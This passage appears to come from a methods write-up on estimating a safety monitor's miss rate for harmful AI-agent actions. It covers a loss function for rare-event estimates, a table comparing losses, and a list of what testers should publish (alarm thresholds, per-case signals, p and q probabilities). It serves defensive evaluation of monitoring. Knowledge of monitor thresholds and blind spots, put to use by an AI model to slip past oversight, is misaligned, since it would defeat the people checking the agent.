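The small number ε keeps the loss finite when E is zero. Raising α penalizes underestimates more heavily, and at α = 1.5 the penalty is about the same as for overestimates. To average over events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by P^(α−2), so that an error by a given factor counts about equally however rare the event is. The table uses this scaling and sets ε to a thousandth of P.

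| Estimate | Squared relative error | Log error | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | 59 | 993 |
| A tenth of the true value | 0.81 | 1 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Ten times the true value | 81 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The cautious direction is opposite for the two parts of a miss rate, so a tester could use α = 2 for missed cases and α = 1 for caught ones. Without ε, α = 1 reverses the penalties for α = 2, so it penalizes a tenfold overestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate.

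### What to publish with the estimate

Other people can recompute a miss rate only if they have the individual harmful cases. In the running example there are about 320 of them, which fit in a small file. A tester should publish:

- The unit of counting, the harm rule, the alarm threshold, and the versions and settings of the agent and its tools.
- The source and dates of the logs behind the deployment distribution, and the share of use assigned to each situation.
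- How the search chose the test distribution, how many runs that took, and whether the distribution was fixed before the final runs.
- For each harmful case, the situation, its probabilities under p and q, the signal on the first harmful step, and who or what labelled it.
- The number of runs and harmful cases for each situation, including situations with no harmful cases, and the false-alarm rate.
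- The estimates of P(missed) and P(caught), with their errors, the effective sample size of the harmful cases, and the share of weight held by the heaviest one.
- Every check the tester ran, including the ones that failed, and any situations left out of the test.

Listing p and q separately, not just the weight, lets readers recalculate the miss rate when the shares of use change. Including the signal's value lets them recalculate it for a different alarm threshold. Readers can also compare the counts by situation with the shares of use to see whether the test found no harm in a situation that makes up most of real use.
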